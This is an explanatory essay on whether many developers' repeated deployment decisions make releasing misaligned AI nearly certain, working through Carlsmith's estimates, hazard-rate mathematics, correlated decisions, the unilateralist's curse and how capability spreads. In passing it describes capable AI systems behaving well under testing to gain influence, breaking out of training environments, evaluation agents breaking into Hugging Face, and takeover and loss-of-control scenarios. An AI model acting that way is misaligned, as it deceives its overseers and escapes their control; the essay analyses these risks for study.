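# Does risk across many developers and many years make the deployment of misaligned AI inevitable?

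## What does the argument say?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) decide whether to deploy each new model. A recurring argument in writing on AI risk holds that, given enough of these decisions, some developer will deploy a dangerous system. Even if every developer is careful and nearly always holds back a system it has reason to fear, each decision carries a small chance of release, and several developers each decide many times. A solution to the technical problem that makes such systems dangerous could prevent this, as could a lasting form of governance.

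A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend, in ways that could include taking power from people. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, separates this from ordinary malfunction. A trading program that tries to make money and picks the wrong stock is incompetent, but its goal was the intended one. Not every misaligned system threatens humanity. Carlsmith gives the example of a program controlling an electrical grid that, in certain storms, sends electricity to one town and neglects another. This does harm, but the program does not try to gain or keep control. The systems that worry him outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as military strategy or persuasion, and make plans with a realistic understanding of what they would gain from control over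 people. Such a system might behave well on almost every input and badly on a few, so its developer might not know it is misaligned.

Deployment means putting a system to use where its actions affect the world, including inside the company that built it. Carlsmith treats it as a single moment, like a product launch, but grants that in practice it is often a series of small decisions that each give the system a little more influence. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses the word much more narrowly, only for the integration of AI into critical and widely connected infrastructure such as military command. A system can also begin to affect the world without anyone deciding to deploy it. Carlsmith calls a breakout from the training environment "unintentional deployment". Something close to that happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation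 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the evaluation organisation METR reported that August.

People would deploy a system that might turn on its makers mostly because it is useful. Carlsmith lists profit, power, prestige, the hope of curing diseases, the need to keep up with a competitor and the wish to stop somebody else from deploying first. Much of the harm from a failure falls on other people, as with carbon emissions, and one more deployment may add little to the total danger. Competition adds to the pressure, because a developer that would take longer over safety if its lead were secure has reason to hurry when a rival is close, and its haste gives the rival the same reason. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that a developer that stops does not remove the danger, because its rivals go on creating it. Other pressures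 encourage caution. Carlsmith notes that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly, and that drug companies also race to be first without a collapse in drug safety. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* hypothesizes that a first-mover advantage in war leads actors to deploy hastily, but adds that they may grow more careful when an error could lose them the fight.

Developers may also deploy a misaligned system because they mistakenly believe it is safe. Carlsmith worries about systems that appear to behave well, since he does not expect developers to release ones that visibly misbehave. Testers can only try the situations they think of, and a capable system with long-term goals has a reason to behave well under test, since deployment would give it more influence. He imagines scientists who breed chimpanzees cleverer than humans and keep them in a laboratory, where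 they will design vaccines in return for food. When a pandemic breaks out, the pressure to use the chimpanzees is enormous, and anyone who refuses falls behind those who use them. When many people decide separately, the one who goes ahead will often be the one who most underestimates the risk. Carlsmith compares this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the person who overvalued the prize.

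### The premises

Writers who rely on the argument seldom set it out in full. Assembled from its parts, it has five premises.

1. Several actors are able to deploy a misaligned system that is capable of serious harm.
2. Each of them faces the decision repeatedly, with every new model and every new use.
3. Each decision carries some chance of deployment, and that chance does not dwindle to nothing.
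4. The chances are not perfectly correlated. Restraint by one developer on one occasion does not guarantee restraint by the others, or by the same developer next time.
5. Nothing ends the sequence: no universally used solution to alignment arrives, and no system of governance holds for good.

Therefore, in the long run, it is nearly certain that some developer deploys such a system.

The conclusion depends on multiplying the chances of restraint at each decision, so the chance that restraint never fails shrinks as the number of decisions grows. No developer has to be reckless or malicious. The condition about correlation is meant to exclude a world in which every decision depends on one shared fact. If alignment turned out to be easy, for example, every developer's system would be safe, and a thousand decisions would carry no more risk than one. Carlsmith names the ease of alignment as a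 source of such correlation. Strictly, the argument needs more than imperfect correlation. If there is a 30% chance that alignment is easy for everyone, the total risk cannot exceed 70%, however many decisions are made.

Carlsmith writes that over time and across many actors, "small risks can accumulate". He argues that a larger number of actors raises the risk of some failure, because even if many are cautious, some plausibly won't be. Developers who skimp on safety may also scale up faster, which would put the most powerful systems in the least careful hands, though he thinks responsibility tends to go along with talent and resources. He does not conclude that deploying misaligned AI is inevitable. He says that similar pressures exist in many industries, and that what safety problems they produce is an empirical question.

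### Three conclusions

The argument's premises directly support only the conclusion that somebody will deploy a misaligned AI system at some time. They do not directly support the further conclusions that this will happen by a given date or that it will cause a catastrophe.

Estimating when misaligned AI would be deployed requires knowing how many decisions developers make each year and the chance that each one leads to such a deployment. The premises are consistent with a chance of one in ten or one in ten million, which would put the expected deployment in different historical eras.

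After a misaligned system is deployed, a catastrophe still requires that the system meet circumstances in which it seeks power and that people fail to stop it. Carlsmith calls stopping it "correction". Some correction may be easy, as when a laboratory notices that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. Even a very damaging failure can fall far short of ending human control.

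Read loosely, the claim that misaligned AI will be deployed at some time hardly needs an argument. Cappelen and colleagues point to a running list of nearly a hundred alignment failures kept by the AI company DeepMind. If such failures counted, misaligned AI would already have been deployed many times. The conclusion is interesting only for systems that could do serious harm, so the premises should include that condition.

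The conclusions can differ widely in probability, as Carlsmith's estimates illustrate. In 2021 he assigned a probability to each step in a chain of claims about the world by 2070, assuming the earlier steps held. The right-hand column gives the running product.

| Claim, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful, planning AI systems become feasible | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
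| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

The 14% covers only cases where misaligned systems do a trillion dollars' worth of harm. A misaligned system can be deployed without doing that much, so an estimate for deployment alone would have to be higher. Carlsmith calls his figures unstable and reports that low and high settings move the final number between about 1% and 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

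### How long is the long run?

Carlsmith picked 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. He says later dates would raise his estimates. Cappelen and colleagues use a time frame of a few thousand years, though they think their points also apply to shorter ones. A constant one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster per year comes to about 5% over the 49 years between Carlsmith's report and 2070, and to about 95% over 3,000 years. Two people could therefore agree about how dangerous AI is in any given year and still disagree about whether disaster is likely, because they are considering different periods.

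The long time frame also changes which obstacles matter. Cappelen and colleagues identify four ways humanity might survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, a ban stops it, powerful systems have goals that leave people alone, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. A shortage of training data might hold AI back for decades, but that delay matters little over millennia. A ban would have to last for thousands of years. They find cases in which accidents turned societies against a technology, as the Hindenburg disaster did with airships, but none in which the reaction shaped a technology for a thousand years. They use the accumulation argument against reliable detection, since small risks that are not perfectly correlated add up.

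Yet the argument does not make destruction nearly certain. The probability of destruction is the chance that all four routes to survival fail, each given the failure of the ones before. If each route has a 50% chance of working, that probability is 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%. A long time horizon makes every route less plausible, but any one that holds is enough to prevent destruction.

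### The perpetual safety machine

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a more absolute version of the argument in a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. The host asks how likely it is that superintelligent AI, meaning AI superior to all humans in all domains, will destroy civilisation. Yampolskiy asks for the timeframe and is given a hundred years. He then compares controlling such a system to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He grants that developers might do a good job with the next few models, but says that the systems will keep improving, eventually modify themselves, and encounter people who want them to do harm. Someone whose account is hacked can get a new password, he argues, but a failure that kills everyone allows no second try, so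 the most complex software ever made would have to work without a bug on the first attempt and stay that way for a century or more. He accepts that defenders can keep up for a while, but not indefinitely.

Yampolskiy's argument adds up risk over every moment at which an existing system might fail, whereas the five premises add it up over developers' decisions to deploy. His conclusion therefore concerns the loss of control after somebody has built a superintelligence, and it leaves open whether anybody will. He confirmed this on The Great Simplification (2026), a podcast recorded on 1 September 2026, where he said that his much-quoted figure of 99% "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence". He thinks that people could refrain from building one, and he calls for a permanent ban because he thinks a pause would not be enough. He does use the many-actors step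 to explain why the companies carry on. A laboratory that stops alone gets replaced while the others continue, so he thinks everyone has to stop at the same time.

The argument relies heavily on the analogy with perpetual motion. Perpetual motion would break a law of physics, but nobody has an equivalent law for software. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which lays out the Fridman interview as numbered premises, includes the unstated premise that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely. That is a fair generalisation from experience, but most bugs are harmless. Fridman objected that it is a big leap from a system that does something unintended to one that destroys civilisation. Yampolskiy answered that damage is proportional to capability, and that today's failures are limited because today's systems are. That explains why a failure could be vast, but it does not show that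 each system must eventually fail in the worst way it can. Yampolskiy's earlier *On Controllability of AI* (2020) began from the point that nobody had formally established that superintelligence can be controlled, then gave arguments and evidence that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled.

Other writers apply the idea of accumulating risk differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent voice on AI catastrophe, adds a deadline, because he thinks restraint by the leading developers only gives weaker ones time to catch up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom extends the idea from AI to invention in general, which he compares to drawing balls from an urn that may hold a ruinous one. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that a system that almost never fails will still fail often if people use it millions of times, and that one that can copy itself may spread a single failure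 widely. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) comes closest to a formula. It supposes that people must succeed at overseeing a superhuman system at regular intervals, and that one failure means permanent loss of control. The probability of keeping control then falls exponentially, and the paper proposes measuring safety by the half-life of control, the time it takes for that probability to drop to one half.

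## How does a small chance per decision become near-certainty?

Suppose that ten developers are able to deploy a misaligned system capable of serious harm. Each decides twice a year whether to deploy one, and each decision has a 1% chance of ending in deployment. Suppose also, for now, that the decisions are independent. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the real chance, and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI companies' safety practices.

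### Counting decisions

The chance that a developer holds back on one occasion is 99%. The chance that restraint survives two occasions is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, and every further decision multiplies the running figure by 0.99 again. If p is the chance of deployment at each decision and n is the number of decisions, restraint holds every time with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that it fails at least once is whatever remains:

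1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose ten developers each decide twice a year whether to deploy a model, and each decision carries an independent 1% chance of deploying a misaligned one. They make 200 decisions in ten years. Since 0.99^200 is about 0.13, the chance of at least one misaligned deployment in that time is about 87%. After twenty years and 400 decisions, it is about 98%. It passes 99% at the 459th decision, near the end of the 23rd year.

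Multiplying 1% by 200 gives the expected number of deployments, which in this example is two over ten years. It doesn't give a probability, which can't exceed 100%. Sometimes there would be three or four deployments, and in about 13% of cases there would be none.

The next table keeps the ten developers and their two decisions a year but varies the chance per decision.

| Years | Decisions | 1% per decision | 0.1% per decision | 0.01% per decision |
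|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 200 | 87% | 18% | 2% |
| 20 | 400 | 98% | 33% | 4% |
| 100 | 2,000 | over 99.9% | 86% | 18% |

If every decision is ten times safer, the cumulative risk takes roughly ten times as long to reach a given level. Developers with a 0.1% chance per decision take a century to reach the level that developers with a 1% chance reach in a decade. Any fixed chance above zero eventually makes the outcome nearly certain, and greater care only delays that point.

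To keep the ten-year total under 10%, (1 − p)^200 has to stay above 0.9. The 200th root of 0.9 is about 0.99947, so p has to stay below about 0.00053, or 1 in 1,900. That is one-nineteenth of the starting assumption, and at that rate the total would still reach 19% after twenty years.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that he wants proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, the level he associates with nuclear reactors. Even at 1 in 1,900 per decision, the ten developers would have about a 1% chance of deploying misaligned AI each year, a million times Russell's figure. The comparison is loose, because deploying misaligned AI need not lead to loss of control. But if restraint were the only protection, meeting his standard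 would require a chance of about one in two billion per decision.

### From decisions to a rate

A system in use might fail on any day, and a developer might change its mind in any week, not only at two scheduled decisions a year. Statisticians describe such risks with a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet.

The step from decisions to rates is short. Divide a period into many brief intervals. In each one the chance of the event is the hazard rate multiplied by the length of the interval, a very small number x. The chance that nothing happens in that interval is 1 − x, which for small x is almost exactly e^(−x). Multiplying these chances together means adding up the exponents, so the chance of getting through the whole period is e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over time. The chance that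 the event has happened by the end is

1 − e^(−H)

In the example, 20 decisions a year at 1% each make a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, so the total, H, reaches 2 after ten years. The formula then gives a probability of 86.5%, compared with 86.6% from counting decisions. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's study of proposals to slow AI development, gives a smaller case in which a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, making the chance of catastrophe in that year about 11%.

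The continuous form is useful because the rate can vary. *Observed and Normative Discount Functions in Addiction and other Diseases* uses the same expression for the chance that a system with a changing rate of failure is still working at a given time. The chance of at least one deployment of misaligned AI depends only on the total hazard, H. A hazard of 0.1 a year for five years and then 0.3 a year for five more, perhaps because more developers have caught up, gives an H of 2, the same as a steady 0.2 over the ten years. An H of 0.7 corresponds to a chance of about 50%, and an H of 4.6 to 99%. Near-certainty therefore requires H to keep growing. A constant hazard rate guarantees that it will, but a falling one may not.

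The half-life of control from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* is another way of writing the same thing. If the intervals between acts of oversight have length τ and each act has a chance p of failing, there have been t/τ occasions after a time t, and the chance of still being in control is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

Setting this equal to one half and solving for the time gives the half-life:

half-life = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

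The fraction is the number of occasions after which the chance of survival falls to 50%. With p at 1%, it is about 69. Together, the ten developers make a decision every 18 days on average, so 69 decisions, or one half-life, take about 3.5 years. Ten years is nearly three half-lives, which reduces the chance of unbroken restraint to about 13%, as before. Here, though, the formula measures how long all the developers hold back, not how long people keep control.

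Lowering p or raising τ lengthens the half-life. If p were 1 in 1,900 per decision, the half-life would be about 66 years. If each developer decided once a year instead of twice, the half-life would double to about seven years, provided p stayed the same. It might not, since a developer that releases half as often may make bigger jumps each time.

### What a monthly cap allows

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, proposes limiting AI companies' hazard rate directly. Outside assessors with access to each company would estimate the existential risk it was running, and the government would require it to stay under a threshold, for example 1% per company per month.

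If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk of catastrophe for a year, their combined exposure would be 36 company-months. Assuming the companies' risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99^36, or about 30%. After eighteen months it would be 42%.

The second figure is close to the AI Futures Project's own. The group imagines three leading companies and eighteen months between AI that fully automates coding and AI that dominates the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. It supposes that the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that period would be 75% at full speed. Regulation of this kind might reduce the chance to around 40%, which the group translates into an average of roughly 1% per company per month. The same method gives about 2.5% per company per month at full speed. The group calls the 1% threshold "enormously high" and points out that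 the US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

These totals depend on how long the danger lasts. If the slower pace stretched the eighteen months to thirty, companies that stayed exactly at the cap would reach a total risk of 60%. Slowing down therefore helps only if the risk per month falls by a larger factor than the number of months rises. A monthly cap also doesn't limit how many months the risk continues. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a companion paper, Gan notes that the 75% figure covers only the takeoff period, so it gives the total risk only if the danger ends with that period. If three companies each continued to run a 1% risk per month for ten years, the total would be 97%.

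Gan shows that a monthly limit on the hazard of catastrophe only loosely limits the total risk. In his scenario, the combined hazard from all three companies may not exceed about 0.049 a month, and development can take up to thirty months. The chance of catastrophe could then reach 77% without any company breaking the rule, compared with 75% at full speed. Yet the chance is only 8% in his simulation of one policy that obeys the limit. In that simulation, the companies spend a year on safety research before they resume development, and their hazard reaches the limit only at the very end. Gan suggests that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the total directly. His numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgments and are not estimates of real risk, but the gap between 77% and 8% does not depend on those judgments being right, because it arises from limiting the monthly hazard instead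 of the total.

### Decisions that share a cause

The 30% figure for three companies and the 87% figure for ten developers are correct only if the developers' risks are independent. If either all three companies had a catastrophe or none did, their combined risk for the year would be 11%, the same as for one company.

Whether or not the decisions are independent, the chance that restraint lasts through n decisions is the chance that it holds at the first, times the chance that it holds at the second given that it held at the first, and so on. Assuming independence lets us use 99% at every step, however many times developers have already held back.

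Suppose instead that the world is equally likely to be careful or careless. The chance of deployment per decision is 0.1% in the careful world and 1.9% in the careless one, so the average is still 1%. After 200 decisions, the chance of at least one deployment is 18% in the careful world and 98% in the careless one. The average of those is about 58%, well short of the 87% that a fixed 1% chance per decision would give.

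The total drops because much of the extra danger in the careless world comes from repeat deployments of misaligned systems, which add nothing to the chance of at least one. Nearly doubling the chance per decision therefore raises the total only from 87% to 98%, while cutting that chance to a tenth lowers the total to 18%.

Ten years without a deployment would also be evidence that we live in the careful world. Restraint lasts that long 82% of the time in the careful world and 2% of the time in the careless one, so an observer who began by thinking the two worlds equally likely would now be 97% confident of living in the careful one. Their estimate of the chance of deployment at the next decision would fall from 1% to about 0.15%. This drop would reflect only the change in the observer's belief, since the actual chance per decision is constant in each world.

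Developers' decisions could succeed or fail together for several reasons. Developers read the same evidence, so one alarming test result might persuade all of them to hold back. They train their systems by similar methods, so a method that works for one may work for the rest, and a hidden flaw may affect them all. A regulator may also apply one standard to every company in its jurisdiction. Each of these links some of the 200 decisions, which reduces the number of separate chances for something to go wrong. The following cases show how large that reduction can be while every decision keeps its 1% chance.

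| How the decisions are tied together | Separate chances in ten years | At least one deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision is independent | 200 | 87% |
| All ten developers decide alike in each half-year round | 20 | 18% |
| Each developer always repeats its own first decision | 10 | 10% |
| All developers make the same decision every time | 1 | 1% |

If the decisions are perfectly correlated, as in the last case, risk doesn't compound. The first decision settles the other 199, so waiting longer adds no risk. But the expected number of deployments is two in every case. When decisions are independent, most decades see at least one deployment, whereas perfect correlation gives a 1% chance of 200 at once. Someone who thinks a single deployment would be fatal should prefer correlation. Someone who thinks society could cope with one bad system, but not with the same flaw in every system,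 has some reason to fear correlation.

Correlation also doesn't reduce the shared risk itself. If there is a 40% chance that every developer relies on an alignment method that secretly fails, the total risk may be 40% from the start. A shared cause also offers little protection unless it governs nearly every route to deployment. Suppose a common regulator makes all ten developers hold back, but each decision still carries an independent 0.1% chance of an accident, a theft or a deliberate breach. The total risk from those exceptions alone is 18% after ten years and 86% after a hundred. The original argument can therefore still reach near-certainty when decisions are strongly correlated, as long as some independent chance remains and does not shrink.

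Dependence between decisions could also raise the overall risk. If restraint by nine developers made deployment more profitable for the tenth, the tenth would be more likely to deploy when the others held back. In the extreme case, at most one decision would ever lead to deployment, so the individual chances would add up. Fifty decisions with a 1% chance each would then carry a 50% risk, compared with 39% if they were independent, and a hundred would make deployment certain.

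### When nobody knows the rate

The hazard rate could take a whole range of values, beyond those of a careful world and a careless one. The mathematics for handling this uncertainty comes partly from research on why people and animals prefer rewards now to rewards later. A future reward may never arrive, so its present value depends on the chance that nothing goes wrong in the meantime. If the hazard rate is known and constant, that chance falls exponentially with the delay. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) showed how uncertainty about the rate can account for the way people discount. *Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018) explains that in most situations nobody knows the rate, and that Sozou proposed spreading belief across possible rates with an exponential prior.

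An exponential prior treats very low rates as the most plausible and higher ones as steadily less so. If its mean is 5% a year, it gives about an 18% chance that the true rate is below 1% a year and a 14% chance that it is above 10%. To find the overall chance of survival, one weights each possible rate by its probability of being the true one, as *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes. For a given hazard rate λ, survival over t years has probability e^(−λt). Under an exponential prior with mean k, the density at λ is (1/k) × e^(−λ/k). Multiplying the two and adding up over every possible λ gives

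chance of survival = 1 / (1 + kt)

If the annual rate is uncertain with a mean of 5%, then over 100 years kt is 5 and the chance of survival is one in six, or about 17%. If the rate is known to be exactly 5%, the chance of survival is e^(−5), or about 0.7%. Two people could both give 5% as their best estimate for next year and differ by a factor of about 25 on the chance of surviving the century.

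Almost all of the 17% comes from worlds in which the true rate was low all along. An observer who reached the hundredth year safely would lower their estimate of the annual hazard to about 0.8%. As in the careful and careless worlds, the estimate would fall because the observer had learned more about the rate, which stayed constant.

The choice of prior matters a great deal. Suppose somebody is certain that the rate lies between 4% and 6%, with every value in between equally likely. The chance of surviving a century is then 0.8%, barely better than with a known rate of 5%. Uncertainty raises the chance of survival much only if it extends to rates close to zero, so the important disagreement is less about the best estimate than about how likely the hazard is to be tiny. Even with the exponential prior, the chance of surviving a thousand years is only about 2%, though this is enormously higher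 than with a known rate of 5%. The total risk approaches 100% over time unless the prior gives some probability to a hazard of exactly zero, such as a world where alignment turns out to be easy for everyone.

We can treat the ten developers' 1% in the same way, by taking their combined hazard of 0.2 a year as only the mean of an exponential prior. The chance of deployment within one year barely changes, from 18% to 17%, but the chance within ten years falls from 87% to 67%, and within twenty years from 98% to 80%. So the near-certainty in the original example comes partly from treating an invented number as if it were known.

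### The most optimistic developer decides

A 1% chance could arise without greed or haste if developers differ only in how dangerous they think a system is. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of agents who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can take an action that affects them all. Each estimates the action's value separately and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful action will therefore happen whenever at least one agent overestimates its value enough to think it is positive. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It is related to the winner's curse in auctions, but the agents are not seeking private gain.

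In their model, each agent's estimate is the true value of an action plus an independent random error. Suppose the typical size of the error, its standard deviation, is 1 and the true value is −1, so the action is moderately harmful. Each agent then has about a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good idea. The chance that at least one of N agents does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as before, with agents in place of decisions. It is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten.

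The developers' 1% fits this model if the harm is larger, about 2.3 times the typical error. With ten well-meaning developers, the chance that at least one misjudges the system would then be about 10% in each round and 87% over twenty rounds.

The group as a whole may know enough to avoid the mistake. The average of many independent estimates becomes more accurate as the group grows, but when anyone can act alone, the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which becomes less accurate. Among ten estimates with a typical error of 1, the highest is too high by about 1.5 on average. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, believing they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same before him. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

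The paper suggests several ways to make it less likely that one person's error decides the outcome for everyone. Agents can share their information, which makes their estimates more alike, though they may still disagree. They can also require a higher estimate before acting. In a version of the model where the true value might be good or bad, two agents do best if each acts only on an estimate above 0.54, and four do best if each waits for an estimate above 1. Or they can leave the decision to a single member or a vote. If one body decided for all ten developers, with the same 1% chance of error per decision, there would be 20 decisions in ten years instead of 200, and the chance of at least one error would fall from 87% to 18%.

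In theory, a majority vote would do much better than that. At least six of the ten developers would have to misjudge the same system, and if their errors were independent, the chance of that would be about two in ten billion. Independent judgment therefore makes a group of developers extremely reliable when most must agree, but dangerous when any one can act alone. The vote's reliability depends heavily on that independence. If all ten relied on the same misleading safety test, the vote would be no better than the test.

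Voluntary deference has sometimes worked. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the pause held until they settled on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. But Bostrom and colleagues observe that national laws can move the problem from developers to countries, because the country with the most favourable opinion of a technology is the most likely to permit it. The curse also works in reverse when an initiative needs everyone's consent. If each of ten developers independently has a 95% chance of agreeing to a pause, the chance that all ten agree is only 60%.

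The model leaves out self-interest, so it probably underestimates the chance per decision that a developer deploys misaligned AI. Commercial pressure could lead a developer to deploy an AI even when it honestly expects deployment to do more harm than good overall.

Critics also doubt that unilateral action is a curse at all. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites a concession in the original paper, that the historical record does not clearly favour a general rule of conformity. Dissidents and mavericks account for a good deal of progress, and Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with the same access presumably would not have. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, or that past societies may have been so deferential that an extra push towards independent action did some good. The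 critics' objection is a serious one to discouraging unilateral action in general, but it has less force against the calculation for AI, which counts only dangerous systems, and a single optimist is enough for one of those to be deployed. However, developers have to choose a rule before they know which systems are dangerous, and a rule strict enough to stop the most optimistic developer from deploying a dangerous system will also hold back some useful ones.

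## How many developers will be able to deploy dangerous AI?

In the example of ten developers who each decide twice a year, the number of developers stays at ten, even over a century. Yudkowsky expects the number of actors able to build dangerous AI to grow, and he argues that this growth sets a deadline for solving alignment. He made this argument in a 2022 essay and again in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

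### Yudkowsky's time limit

The argument starts from the point at which the leading developer can build a system that could destroy the world. Other actors own the same kinds of chips, and researchers keep improving the algorithms and publishing their findings. Yudkowsky wrote that five more actors would be able to build such a system within two years. Weaker actors would follow, with smaller and smaller shares of the world's computing power.

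If all the powerful developers agreed to hold back, they would only delay the deadline, because the computing power needed to build dangerous AI would keep falling until somebody outside the agreement had enough. Removing the deadline would take a complete halt to progress in both hardware and software, everywhere. Building a weak, harmless system wouldn't remove it. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later.

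He describes one way to avoid this outcome. While few developers have a powerful system, one of them could use it for a "pivotal act" that prevents anyone else from building a misaligned one. His example, which he admits is a mild exaggeration, is burning every graphics chip. Any system capable of that would be dangerous, so its developer would have to align it on the first serious attempt, and before weaker actors caught up.

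Under Yudkowsky's argument, n in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n grows faster every year. Suppose two more developers joined the original ten each year, with everything else in the example unchanged. There would then be 380 decisions over ten years instead of 200, and the chance of at least one misaligned deployment would rise from 87% to 98%. The new developers would probably also be harder to bring under a shared regulator, which would make their decisions less correlated with those of the leading developers.

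The book keeps this reasoning but proposes a worldwide halt, which the essay mentioned only as an exception. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that better algorithms will let fewer and fewer chips pose a threat, so stopping "gets harder every month". They add in *Why a research ban?*, also in the supplement, that if powerful AI ever became trainable on ordinary consumer hardware, preventing it would require much more intrusive measures, which would fail sooner. They therefore want to stop research on algorithms as well as the growth of computing power.

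Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, reports that the book proposes making it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The supplement puts a top training run at more than 100,000 chips, but if the computing power needed for a fixed capability halved every nine months, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take eight in about ten years. Today's strongest models are not superintelligent, so this shows how quickly a threshold could fall but not when eight chips would be enough to train a dangerous model.

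### How fast does capability spread?

The most direct evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable chips can download, run and modify them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, so open-weight models have stayed close behind but have not been catching up.

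The lag is longer on some tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. If that applied to Epoch's average, four months would become seven or eight. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that produced Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. They say hardly anyone did economically valuable work with the much-publicised DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025.

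All these lags are well under Yudkowsky's two years, but no open-weight model is yet the sort of system he fears, and a company that has published every model so far might keep a dangerous one to itself. If it did publish one, anyone who could rent the hardware, not just the company, could deploy it, and the company could no longer withdraw it.

*Is the cat out of the bag* ranks the other ways capability spreads, roughly by effect. The first is the theft, leak or deliberate release of trained models. The second is distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Cheaper computing, published technical details, conference gossip and staff who change employers also contribute.

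### The falling price of a fixed capability

Someone who can't obtain a leading developer's model may still be able to train an equivalent for much less. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021, halving roughly every six months. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing power to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which would mean the cost halved about every seven months.

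Two trends combine to produce these falls. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years. Better algorithms also reduced the computation needed to reach a fixed accuracy on images, halving it about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Researchers call this algorithmic improvement catch-up progress, because it makes matching an existing result cheaper. Together, the two rates would halve the cost about every six and a half months, close to the observed figures.

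Epoch's data suggest that something similar has happened more recently with much larger models. Epoch estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher on Epoch's index after training with about 6 × 10^24 operations, some 86 times fewer. Epoch labels the Grok 4 estimate speculative, and the scores are too uncertain to show which model is better. We also can't attribute the whole difference to better algorithms, since xAI may have used its computing power inefficiently and Moonshot could learn from what others had published. The cause hardly matters for counting developers, because a company that reaches the same capability adds to the count however it got there.

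### Why do the leaders stay ahead?

If training keeps getting cheaper, it may seem that everybody should end up level. Pilz and colleagues explain why they don't. They write a model's performance as

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money invested in training, f_h converts money into computation, and f_a converts computation into performance. Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a. A developer can use the gain to reach an old level of performance for less money, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It can also spend as much as before and reach a higher level, which they call the performance effect. Small developers reach what was recently the frontier, while large ones use the same improvements to move beyond it. The leaders' spending has also grown faster than everyone else's, which widens the gap, and they keep some of their best algorithms private.

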